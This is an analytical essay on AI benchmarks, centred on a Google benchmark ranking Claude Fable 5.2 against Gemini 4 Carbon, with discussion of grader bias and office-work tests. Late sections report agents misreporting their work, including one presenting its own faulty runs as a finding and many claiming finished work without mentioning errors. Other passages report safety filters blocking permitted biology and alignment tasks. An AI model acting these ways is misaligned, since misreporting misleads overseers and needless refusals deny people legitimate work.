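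*MarrBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring sight alone. It contains 54 classic vision tasks, and the agent has to write a program that draws the answer. The program can't access the image, so the agent can't use it to find edges or measure distances and has to rely on what the model saw. Gemini 4 Argon came first among ten models with 65.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each. Every model scored 14 to 36 points higher when judged on finding roughly the right area than on matching exact pixels.

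This fits the two case studies. Models recognise things better than they locate them precisely, while simple programs measure well but recognise things badly. An agent that can both look and calculate has an advantage over one that can do only one of these.

Scientific images give the clearest evidence of that advantage. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. When the models could only look at the image and answer, the best got 26.5% right. Depending on the model, 83% to 93% of the failures came from misreading the image, such as miscounting cells or taking a value from the wrong place. Errors in the later calculation were much rarer.

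The researchers then let the models crop, enlarge and measure the images with code. Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 26.5% to 60.7%, but GLM-4.6V got slightly worse. The models that improved evidently already had much of the knowledge they needed, but couldn't apply it to the images without code. Using code took 10 to 432 times as many tokens per attempt, and the best agent still failed about a third of the questions. Specialists took an average of 16 minutes per question, including the time to write a detailed justification.

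Lau and colleagues couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked most of the requests. Those blocks make refusals by Fable 5.2 on MKA's biology tasks more plausible, though it is a later version and may behave differently.

High scores on older image tests are a poor guide to work like this. Artificial Analysis lists both GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% on MMMU-Pro, which uses images from exams and textbooks. Carbon scored 64% on VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis's own version of the biology test, though the score is lower partly because a task counts only if all three runs are correct.

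### Does more inspection give better answers?

Agents inspect images in very different ways, and the most thorough ones don't always do best. On VIALS-AA, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% to 59%.

One of the questions asks for the weight range of a protein that appears as a faint spot in an image of a gel. A number and an arrow mark the spot, and a scale along the side gives the weights in kilodaltons (kDa). The correct answer is 40 to 50 kDa. Three models went about it as follows:

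| Model | Turns | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Viewed the image, enlarged it once and viewed it again | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured the scale and calculated the weight at the spot | 40–50 kDa (correct) |
| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Viewed the image 20 times with grids and guide lines | 50–70 kDa (wrong) |

Grok seems to have read the height of the printed label and arrow instead of the spot, and all of its later checks, though careful, repeated this mistake. Sonnet measured the label at about 53 kDa and the spot at 48.7 kDa.

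A model that asks to view an image may not use what comes back. In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to zoom in on parts of a picture, but replaced each enlarged section with a line of text saying that the image had been skipped. Across six image tests, this model scored an average of 1.4 points higher than one that received the enlargements. Most of the benefit apparently came from deciding where to look and what to look for.

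That finding doesn't apply directly to MKA, because the small model was given the full image from the start, whereas an MKA agent sees nothing until it calls view_image. The road task shows that Carbon used what it saw there. But the number of times an agent opens an image is a poor measure of how well it examines the image.

Google ran the view_image experiment only on Carbon, so it can't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 needed 129 turns per task. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that other models may depend on vision to a different degree. In an older test by Scale Labs, GPT-5 did 11 to 14% worse without image tools, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did 2.7% better.

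Using code instead of viewing images is unlikely to explain all of Fable's extra turns if it behaves at all like Carbon, which would have averaged only about 60 turns without its viewer. Running Fable without view_image would help show how much it relies on sight. If it lost many more points than the six Carbon lost, that would suggest Fable benefits more from looking, while a much smaller loss would suggest that its results come more from code and persistence.

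## Can a test built by one competitor be fair?

Google had experts write MKA's tasks, chose the grader and used its own models to help sort the criteria. It then ranked its own model against three from competitors, and it keeps the tasks private. Gemini 4 Carbon came second, so none of this gave it an overwhelming advantage. A small advantage would still matter, because Google markets Carbon as matching the best model at about a sixth of the cost. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 2.22 points on Climb-WSR, but the lead needed to be about 3.2 points to be statistically significant. An unfair advantage of one point for Carbon could therefore have turned a significant lead for Fable into a statistical tie.

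### Did Google train Carbon on the tasks?

Keeping the 200 tasks private helps keep them out of other companies' training data, but it doesn't prevent Google from training on them, because Google has the files, the reference answers and the rubrics. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) notes that developers already use rubrics like these in training. The model attempts a task, a grader marks the result, and training reinforces whatever earned marks. Google could also have trained Carbon on new tasks from the same experts, which would be less blatant and might help nearly as much.

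Singh and colleagues call the 200 tasks a "private evaluation suite", which suggests that Google uses them only for testing. They don't say whether the people who trained Carbon had access to the tasks, or whether Google trained any model on similar ones.

Google seems unlikely to have trained Carbon heavily on the tasks themselves. Carbon missed about 46% of the climb criteria by weight, and a model that had practised on the same files would probably have done much better. Carbon also does well on another company's visual test, VIALS-AA, which uses Handshake AI's questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis ranked it first on that test on 6 November, before Fable 5.2 came out. It led GPT-6 Astra there by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points on MKA's harder criteria. A home advantage could explain the larger lead on MKA, but so could the different subject matter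 or luck.

### How independent is Artificial Analysis?

The main outside check is the public leaderboard, where Fable also came first. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks itself, so Google can't simply misreport the scores. But it can't see what went into Carbon's training.

The companies describe their relationship in different ways. Singh and colleagues write that Artificial Analysis hosts and grades the benchmark "independently". Artificial Analysis writes that it "partnered" with Google on the launch and thanks Google for bringing MKA "exclusively" to its site. According to Rijo, Google's blog post describes MKA as developed with Artificial Analysis. The technical paper has only Google DeepMind authors and credits Artificial Analysis with work on the harness and the leaderboard, so "developed with" may refer only to that work.

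Neither the paper nor Artificial Analysis' article says whether Google or Artificial Analysis paid the other, or who can change the tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes rankings, so an exclusive benchmark is valuable to it and gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Google. Even so, Artificial Analysis ranked a model from one of Google's competitors first on launch day.

### Could Google have picked its luckiest version?

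A company can gain an advantage on a test without training on it, by taking it many times. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale. Their experiments on the live site showed that submitting several versions can help even when the versions are identical.

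Google could have tried many versions of Carbon on MKA before the launch, when its competitors presumably didn't have the tasks. Suppose it tested ten equally good versions, and their Climb-WSR varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the rough upper limit estimated earlier for Carbon. The highest-scoring version would then score about 1.2 points too high on average, which would be enough to hide a significant lead for Fable.

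There is no evidence that Google did this. The extra points would disappear if Google chose a version and then ran it again for the published score. Artificial Analysis got the same 54% for Carbon, so if its runs were separate from Google's, luck probably added little. Repeating the test wouldn't remove a real advantage, though, such as one gained by choosing the version that suited MKA best.

### What did Gemini do as "AI co-author"?

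In their acknowledgements, Singh and colleagues describe two Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, as "AI co-authors" and also thank them for help with coding and editing. The models helped design the benchmark, analyse the results and write the paper, so Carbon helped make the test used to compare it with Fable 5.2.

Gemini's suggestions may have shaped the test. If it helped to choose tasks or edit criteria, the rubrics might favour details that Gemini tends to pick up, or the way it usually organises a report. Human experts wrote the tasks and other experts reviewed them, which limits this risk but doesn't rule it out. Carbon is less likely to have learned the tasks themselves from this work, because Google would have had to train it on the records afterwards.

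Gemini's help could also have lowered Carbon's score. Benchmark designers often try out draft tasks on a model and drop the ones it solves easily. If Google did this with Gemini, the remaining tasks would be unusually hard for Gemini and related models. Singh and colleagues don't say whether they selected tasks this way.

Gemini's role in the analysis may have influenced which comparisons the paper includes and how flatteringly it describes them. Google's human researchers already had an incentive to present Gemini favorably, so this adds little to the conflict of interest. GPT-6 Luna did the grading, and Gemini had no part in it.

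OpenAI also used its own models to help build its office benchmark, GDPval, but it described their role more precisely. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI models screened each submitted task for problems such as missing files or too little difficulty. The experts could ignore the models' comments, and the models couldn't change a task. A similar explanation from Google would answer most of the questions about Gemini's role.

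### Does the OpenAI grader favour OpenAI?

Google had a good reason not to use Gemini to grade the work. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of AI graders that can process images, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a relatively strong preference for its own answers, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had a relatively weak one. Both models are old, but a Gemini grader would have looked unfair even if newer versions don't share this preference.

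GPT-6 Luna is the grader, so the main concern is that it may favor GPT-6 Astra, which is from the same family. Singh and colleagues report "no sign of same-family preference, as GPT-6 Astra ranks last", but ranking last doesn't rule out such a preference. If Astra's work deserved 66% and Luna gave it 3.3 points too many, Astra would score 69.3% and still come last.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how this kind of reasoning goes wrong. They had large models from four families judge pairs of answers written by smaller models from the same families, 9,312 times in all. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where a win counts as 100%, a tie as 50% and a loss as zero:

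| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) The Yi and Qwen judges favoured their own families by the same amount. Yi's bias is harder to see because its judge supported its own family about as much as it supported the others. But Yi's answers were the weakest, and the other judges gave them much less support. Qwen's judge seems heavily biased partly because Qwen's answers were the best.

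Awuni and colleagues could see this because they kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Google could do the same by having a Claude model and a Gemini model regrade the same 800 results. It could also report Luna's disagreements with the human experts separately for each contestant. Singh and colleagues give only combined error rates.

Google's study with human experts is too small for a precise breakdown by model. It covered 50 deliverables, or about 12 per model if Google divided them evenly among the four. A rough calculation from the published error margins suggests that a difference in grading error between two models would then be uncertain by about 4 points either way.

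### What other studies found about AI graders

The study by Pombal and colleagues is the closest to MKA, because its graders also answered yes-or-no questions from a rubric. On two of the study's tests, a program could check whether each verdict was right. An instruction might forbid commas, for example, or a piece of code might have to pass a certain test. The researchers could therefore compare how often a grader marked a failed criterion as met when the answer came from its own model family and when it came from an unrelated model.

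Luna and Astra are related models, so the most relevant results are those for GPT-5 grading another OpenAI model. On the coding test, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, but it was about 12 times as likely to give a false pass to the related model as to unrelated ones. Luna's high overall agreement with experts therefore doesn't prove that it is impartial, since its few mistakes could still favour one company.

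The preference for a relative was weaker on the other tests. On written instructions, it was too small to distinguish from chance. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, GPT-5 was 37% more likely to give its relative a false pass, but the total score it gave that relative was about 1.5 points lower than its general leniency would predict. GPT-5 favoured its own answers on the same test by more than 4 points out of 100.

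OpenAI found a similar problem with its automatic grader for GDPval, which is based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader agreed less with human experts when it judged work by capable OpenAI models, and they link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. They could see the problem because they measured the grader's agreement with experts separately for each model it judged, which Google didn't do.

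Other studies found little or no favouritism:

- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong tendency for leading models to go easier on their own family. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least stable grader and agreed least with people.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared AI graders with human ones on answers from three models. After adjusting for the quality of the answers, it found no significant family preference.
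- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small preferences in both directions. The Gemma and Llama graders favoured their relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while the Qwen grader was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

Favouritism is common enough that Google should have tested for it, but too variable to assume that Luna has it. MKA's setup should reduce any favouritism somewhat, because most of its criteria are factual and Luna can check a number with a program. Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference on criteria about following instructions than on some softer subjects, such as communication.

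### Could Luna prefer Claude to Gemini?

Even if Luna strongly preferred OpenAI's work, only Astra's position would change. The order of Fable and Carbon depends on whether Luna treats Anthropic's work differently from Google's, which can't be inferred from Astra's last place.

The two models are only 1.37 points apart on Overall WSR, so the whole gap would be a grading error if Luna overrated Fable by about that much more than it overrated Carbon. In the comparison with experts, Luna wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that the models had failed. To create the gap through false passes alone, that rate would have to be roughly 9.6% for Fable and 4.6% for Carbon, which is a large difference but not an absurd one.

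An outside grader isn't always neutral between two other companies. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 2.0 points higher than its general leniency would predict, and Google's Gemma 3 27B about 2.6 points lower. OpenAI's smaller grader, GPT-oss-120B, also favored Claude over Gemma, by about 2 points in total. The largest Llama and Qwen graders treated the two models almost alike.

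This is weak evidence about MKA because Gemma is a family of smaller Google models, and the correct verdicts on HealthBench came from a vote of five AI graders, not from doctors. Still, the 4.6-point difference in GPT-5's treatment of the two models is more than three times Fable's lead over Carbon.

Style could also affect the score, whichever company's model did the work. A longer report that discusses more possible values gives Luna more chances to credit a number the agent didn't settle on. Luna sometimes made this mistake in the comparison with experts. Fable generated far more text during its runs, but much of it was reasoning that didn't appear in the finished file. Singh and colleagues don't report how long the finished files were.

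Artificial Analysis' results don't settle this, because it also used Luna as the grader.

### Two Gemini models on the sorting panel

Google used Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to sort the criteria into easier and harder ones. This probably hurts Carbon on Climb-WSR, though it might look like a way to help the model.

A criterion counts as easy only if all four models usually meet it. Anything that either Gemini model usually fails therefore joins the harder group. If Carbon has inherited some of their weaknesses, that group will contain more of the things Carbon is bad at. Here is an exaggerated example with ten equally weighted criteria:

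| Number of criteria | Sorting models | Group | Carbon | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All four fail | Climb | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | Only the two Gemini models fail | Climb | Fails | Meets |
| 2 | All four meet | Regression | Meets | Fails |
| 4 | All four meet | Regression | Meets | Meets |

Carbon and Fable each meet six of the ten criteria, so both have an Overall WSR of 60%. On Regression-WSR, Carbon gets 100% and Fable 67%. But on Climb-WSR, the headline score, Fable gets 50% and Carbon gets zero. Fable's large lead there comes from how the criteria were sorted.

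The real scores weakly match this pattern. Carbon trails Fable on Climb-WSR and leads slightly on Regression-WSR, but that lead is well within the margin of error and may be due to chance.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 should have the same effect on the newer Claude models, and GPT-6.1 Sol should have it on Astra. Google has two models on the panel and the other companies have one each, so the effect is probably largest for Carbon. It is unlikely to be twice as large, because two related models will often fail the same criteria.

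The panel's sorting runs showed Google exactly where its earlier models failed, which could have helped Carbon. If Google's developers used that information to improve Carbon, it would do better on the harder criteria than on new tasks. Singh and colleagues don't say when the sorting took place or who saw the results.

Overall WSR avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the sorting, and Fable leads on this measure too. Google could also recalculate Climb-WSR with one Gemini model on the panel, or none. It already has the verdicts, so this would take almost no extra work.

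### When OpenAI lost its own test

In 2025, OpenAI published results from its GDPval benchmark in which a competitor's model came first. Patwardhan and colleagues compared seven AI models with human professionals on 220 office tasks. Experts in each occupation ranked the work without being told who had produced it. They judged 47.6% of the deliverables from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the professional's. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) described OpenAI's GPT-5 as "a close second", but Gizmodo reported GPT-5's figure as 38.8%, almost nine points below Claude's.

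OpenAI's design was stronger than Google's in some respects and weaker in others:

| | GDPval (2025) | MKA (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded the main results | Human experts | An OpenAI model |
| Attempts per model and task | Three, each graded by three experts | One, graded once |
| Requests and input files open to the public | Those of the 220 tasks behind the results | Those of ten separate tasks |
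| Software used to run the models | Different for different companies | The same for all |

The grading in GDPval wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who knew these habits could have guessed which model had done the work. But the graders were human experts, not a model built by one of the competitors, and outsiders can repeat the tasks.

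GDPval shows that a company may publish a test it loses by a wide margin, so it is less remarkable that Google published a narrow loss. We can't tell from either case how many tests companies have built and withheld because the results were embarrassing. Google also had a favourable result to report alongside its second place, because Carbon cost much less.

### Which concerns could change the order?

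The concerns affect the result in different ways:

| Concern | Who would benefit | Effect on the order of Fable and Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Google trained Carbon on the tasks or similar ones | Carbon | Fable's true lead would be larger |
| Google picked the version of Carbon that did best | Carbon | Fable's true lead would be larger |
| Gemini helped to design the test | Unclear | Could change it slightly in either direction |
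| Luna favours OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Luna is more lenient with Claude or with Gemini | Either | Could reverse it |
| Two Gemini models sorted the criteria | Probably Fable | Could reverse it on Climb-WSR, but not on Overall WSR |
| Luna is equally lenient with every model | All four | Almost none, but all the scores would be too high |

Google's conflict of interest gives little reason to doubt Fable's first place, since most of the ways Google could have helped itself would have raised Carbon's score. There is more reason to doubt the tie, because Fable might have been clearly ahead without such help. Uneven grading by Luna is the possible flaw most likely to put the wrong model first, and Google could check for this with the files it already has.

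The absolute scores are less certain than the order because they also depend on choices that affect all the models alike. Google decided how hard to make the tasks, and the experts decided how many easy checks to include in the rubrics. With more formatting checks, Fable and Carbon might both have scored 80% for the same work.

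## Do other tests of office work give the same order?

Claude Fable 5.2 beat Gemini 4 Carbon on two other tests of professional work from late 2026, by wider margins than on MKA. In ORGWorld, which simulates whole days at a company, Fable completed 69.6% of the days and Carbon 55.4%. In GDPx, a set of very hard specialist tasks from SemiAnalysis, Fable scored 16.4% and Carbon 10.9%. A company choosing a model would react very differently to the 14-point gap on ORGWorld than to the 1.4-point gap on MKA's Overall WSR.

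### A working day at a simulated company

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models in 56 simulated companies. Each company has nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a handbook, which has 29 documents according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent works a nine-hour day without supervision, handling routine requests according to company procedures while keeping a project moving between several departments. The project includes steps that only colleagues can do, so the agent has to ask the right person early enough. New events arrive during the day, and the agent has to work out which jobs have become more urgent.

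Programs then check whether the agent achieved the required business outcomes, kept to the time limits and avoided prohibited actions. A day counts as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited, so an agent that forgets one duty out of 20 gets no credit for that day. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20% of the days, so Carbon's result is strong, though lower than Fable's.

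If each model tried each of the 56 days once, the percentages correspond to 39 days solved for Fable and 31 for Carbon. Only the days that one model solved and the other failed can separate them, so Fable's lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Carbon solved no more than two of the 17 days that Fable failed. If Carbon solved two of those days, Fable solved ten that Carbon failed, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If Carbon solved three, the split would be eleven to three and the figure would be about 6%. On MKA, each model often beat the other by a wide margin on single tasks, so Carbon may well have solved more than two.

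*CoworkerBench* (2026) describes another workplace simulation, in which the colleagues follow scripts written in advance. This makes the comparison fairer because every agent deals with similar colleagues. But real colleagues also misunderstand requests and change their minds, which the scripts may not cover.

### Specialist work that most models fail

Kan and colleagues built GDPx with 14 specialised data suppliers. Its 206 tasks cover chip design, hardware design, materials science, biology, cybersecurity, software engineering, finance, quantitative trading, law, and two kinds of AI research. The researchers chose fields where they expect the strongest models to make the most difference, and left out others such as government and real estate. GDPx is therefore weak evidence about routine office work, although it overlaps with MKA in fields such as law, finance and engineering.

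When SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with just 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3%, Fable second and Carbon fifth. Opus 5.5 and Carbon rank in the opposite order on MKA, but they are only about a point apart on both tests.

Fable leads Carbon by 5.5 points on GDPx. If every task were graded pass or fail, and the two models' results were as closely correlated as on MKA, the margin of error on that lead would be about 4.4 points, so the lead would be statistically significant.

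Refusals probably made Fable's lead smaller. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lowered the overall scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra by sometimes blocking work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on making AI systems act as intended). The researchers also published a ranking without these three fields. They consider both rankings defensible, because a biologist can't use a model that refuses biology work, but someone measuring intelligence may not want to count refusals.

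On GDPx, the cost-performance frontier consists of OpenAI models and, at the cheap end, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Fable and Carbon are not on it, though both are on the frontier for MKA.

### Projects with thousands of files

AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' own office-work benchmark, is closer to ordinary consulting or banking work. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes it as a set of multi-week projects, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. The 91 tasks in the current version come from only four scenarios, so a model that happens to suit one scenario gains a lot.

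The grading combines checks against a rubric with comparisons between two models' work, covering task success, analytical quality and presentation. The result is an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. A higher rating means that a model wins more of its comparisons, and on the standard scale the relationship is:

expected share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon a rating of 1609, behind Grok 4.7 (1638), Muse Wonder (1659) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1678). By the formula, Kimi would win about 60% of its comparisons with Carbon. Carbon is rated lower for presentation (1598) than for analytical quality (1671), although its presentation rating is 293 points higher than Gemini 4 Argon's. A direct comparison can penalise a report for looking worse than its rival even if no criterion describes the fault. MKA's yes-or-no checks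 can't do that, which may be one reason Carbon does better on MKA.

Artificial Analysis published these ratings on 28 October, 12 days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so they can't show which of the two is better at such projects. On the company's main index, Fable has 65 points and Carbon entered with 59, but AA-Briefcase makes up only 15% of that score. Fable ranks first on the index, but it is expensive to run here too. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per index task, and ranks the model last of 73 on cost.

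Artificial Analysis also runs GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's GDPval, outside the index. GDPval-AA would be a poor check on the MKA result, because it shrinks pictures and because Carbon does just as well on the original GDPval without an image viewer as with one. A model could clearly win on GDPval-AA and still be no better at reading drawings and scans.

### How scoring turns a small gap into a large one

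MKA gives credit for each criterion an agent meets, while ORGWorld gives credit only for a perfect day. This difference alone could turn a near tie into a wide gap. Suppose a job has 20 requirements, and an agent has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Then:

share of jobs completed = (chance of meeting one requirement)^20

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Jobs with all 20 met |
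|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

If a job has 20 independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 95% of the time fails almost two thirds of its jobs. The rows for 98% and 97% are close to the ORGWorld results. If every workday had 20 such requirements, Fable would have to meet 98.2% of them and Carbon 97.1% to get their published scores. With partial credit, the gap between them would be about 1.1 points, even smaller than the one on MKA.

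All-or-nothing scoring doesn't always widen a gap. In this example, the effect of a small difference is roughly:

gap in jobs completed = 20 × (chance of meeting one requirement)^19 × gap per requirement

When two agents each meet about 97% of requirements, a one-point difference between them becomes a difference of about 11 points in jobs completed. Near 73%, it becomes a twentieth of a point, because both agents would complete only about 0.2% of their jobs. A very hard test that gives no partial credit can therefore hide a real difference. Kan and colleagues faced this problem in law and finance, the two GDPx fields where the main ranking gives no partial credit, so they gave partial credit there in their second ranking to get more information from the results.

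Real mistakes aren't independent, and how they are spread across jobs can reverse a ranking. An agent that misses one of the 20 requirements in every job meets 95% of requirements but completes no jobs. Another agent that does 80% of its jobs perfectly and meets half of the requirements in the rest meets 90% of requirements and completes 80% of jobs. The first agent would win on a test like MKA, and the second would win on a test like ORGWorld. MKA's published averages don't show which pattern Fable or Carbon is closer to.

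*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measures both partial credit and full completion on the same work. In each of its 101 software assignments, an agent must collect the requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and from company records before writing the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests of new functions but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the full requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but didn't complete a larger share of the assignments. A large gain in partial credit may therefore make no difference to an employer who needs finished work.

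### Changing rules and fewer pictures

The work in ORGWorld also differs from the work in MKA. An MKA agent gets its request and files at the start, and neither changes while it works. In ORGWorld, a new event may affect something the agent has already begun, and the agent has to remember company procedures through a chain of dependent steps. One prohibited action also cancels a whole day's credit, which can't happen on MKA. If Carbon is slightly more likely than Fable to lose track of a duty during a long job, that would lower its score much more on ORGWorld than on MKA.

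*SWE-CoWork* shows how agents lose track of requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Xuan found that agents often failed to follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

Carbon doesn't seem to be generally bad at following rules. In late October, it ranked first on AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 tasks in business software and gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a safety rule. Fable 5.2 wasn't out yet, so the result doesn't show that Carbon is better than Fable.

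Pictures may also explain part of the difference. ORGWorld's handbook, business systems and conversations are probably mostly text, while MKA depends on drawings, scans and maps. If Carbon is particularly strong at vision, MKA would make it look closer to Fable than a text-based test would. Two other results give this some support. Carbon was first on the scientific image test VIALS-AA before Fable 5.2 came out, and Fable leads Carbon by six points on Artificial Analysis' main index, which Artificial Analysis describes as "primarily text-based". But the index also contains a lot of coding and science, so Fable's lead there may have nothing to do with pictures.

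The wider gap on ORGWorld could come from the scoring, the long days, the lack of pictures or luck. The scoring is the simplest explanation because it requires no difference in ability beyond the small one that MKA suggests.

### Would 73% be good enough for an employer?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its own staff's work. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, and its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

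Epoch judged the results by the standard it applies to its employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They write that Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement:

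- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.
- Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but produced a chart so crowded with information that it was hard to understand. A human designer made a simple, clear one.
- Models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

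Newer models didn't change the verdict. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Epoch's trial is small, and its selection of tasks makes the models look slightly worse. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually managed it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the set will always consist of work that AI can't yet do. The number of tasks Epoch has removed would be a better sign of progress.

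Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports a very different result. In its 52 tasks, an agent edits files in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%.

These tasks are much easier to specify than Epoch's, because the brief sets out what to change and every item has a correct result. The scores show that the best agents no longer have much trouble operating office software. Opus 5.5, Terra and three other models lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Using code was still cheaper, at $0.94 per Opus attempt compared with $2.90 in the browser.

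Most of the lost points came from misreading the screen, which caused between 48% and 100% of the losses for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. Opus scored 100% on 50 tasks and lost points only on the two that require following a drawn line, where it must have earned only about half of the available points. MKA also has tasks of this kind, such as tracing the bands between departments in a chart.

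In 349 of 400 finished attempts that had lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no problem. Retrying fixes only some errors. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

MKA's 73% is therefore a poor measure of how much of a job an agent can take over. Epoch's 65% came from a different rubric, but it also counted requirements met, and all of that work still needed a person to correct it. The missing 27% on MKA could likewise include the judgement that the rest of a report depends on, and the agent may well not mention that anything is missing. An employer can reasonably expect a draft with a lot of usable material, but someone would still have to compare the report with the drawings to find the mistakes.
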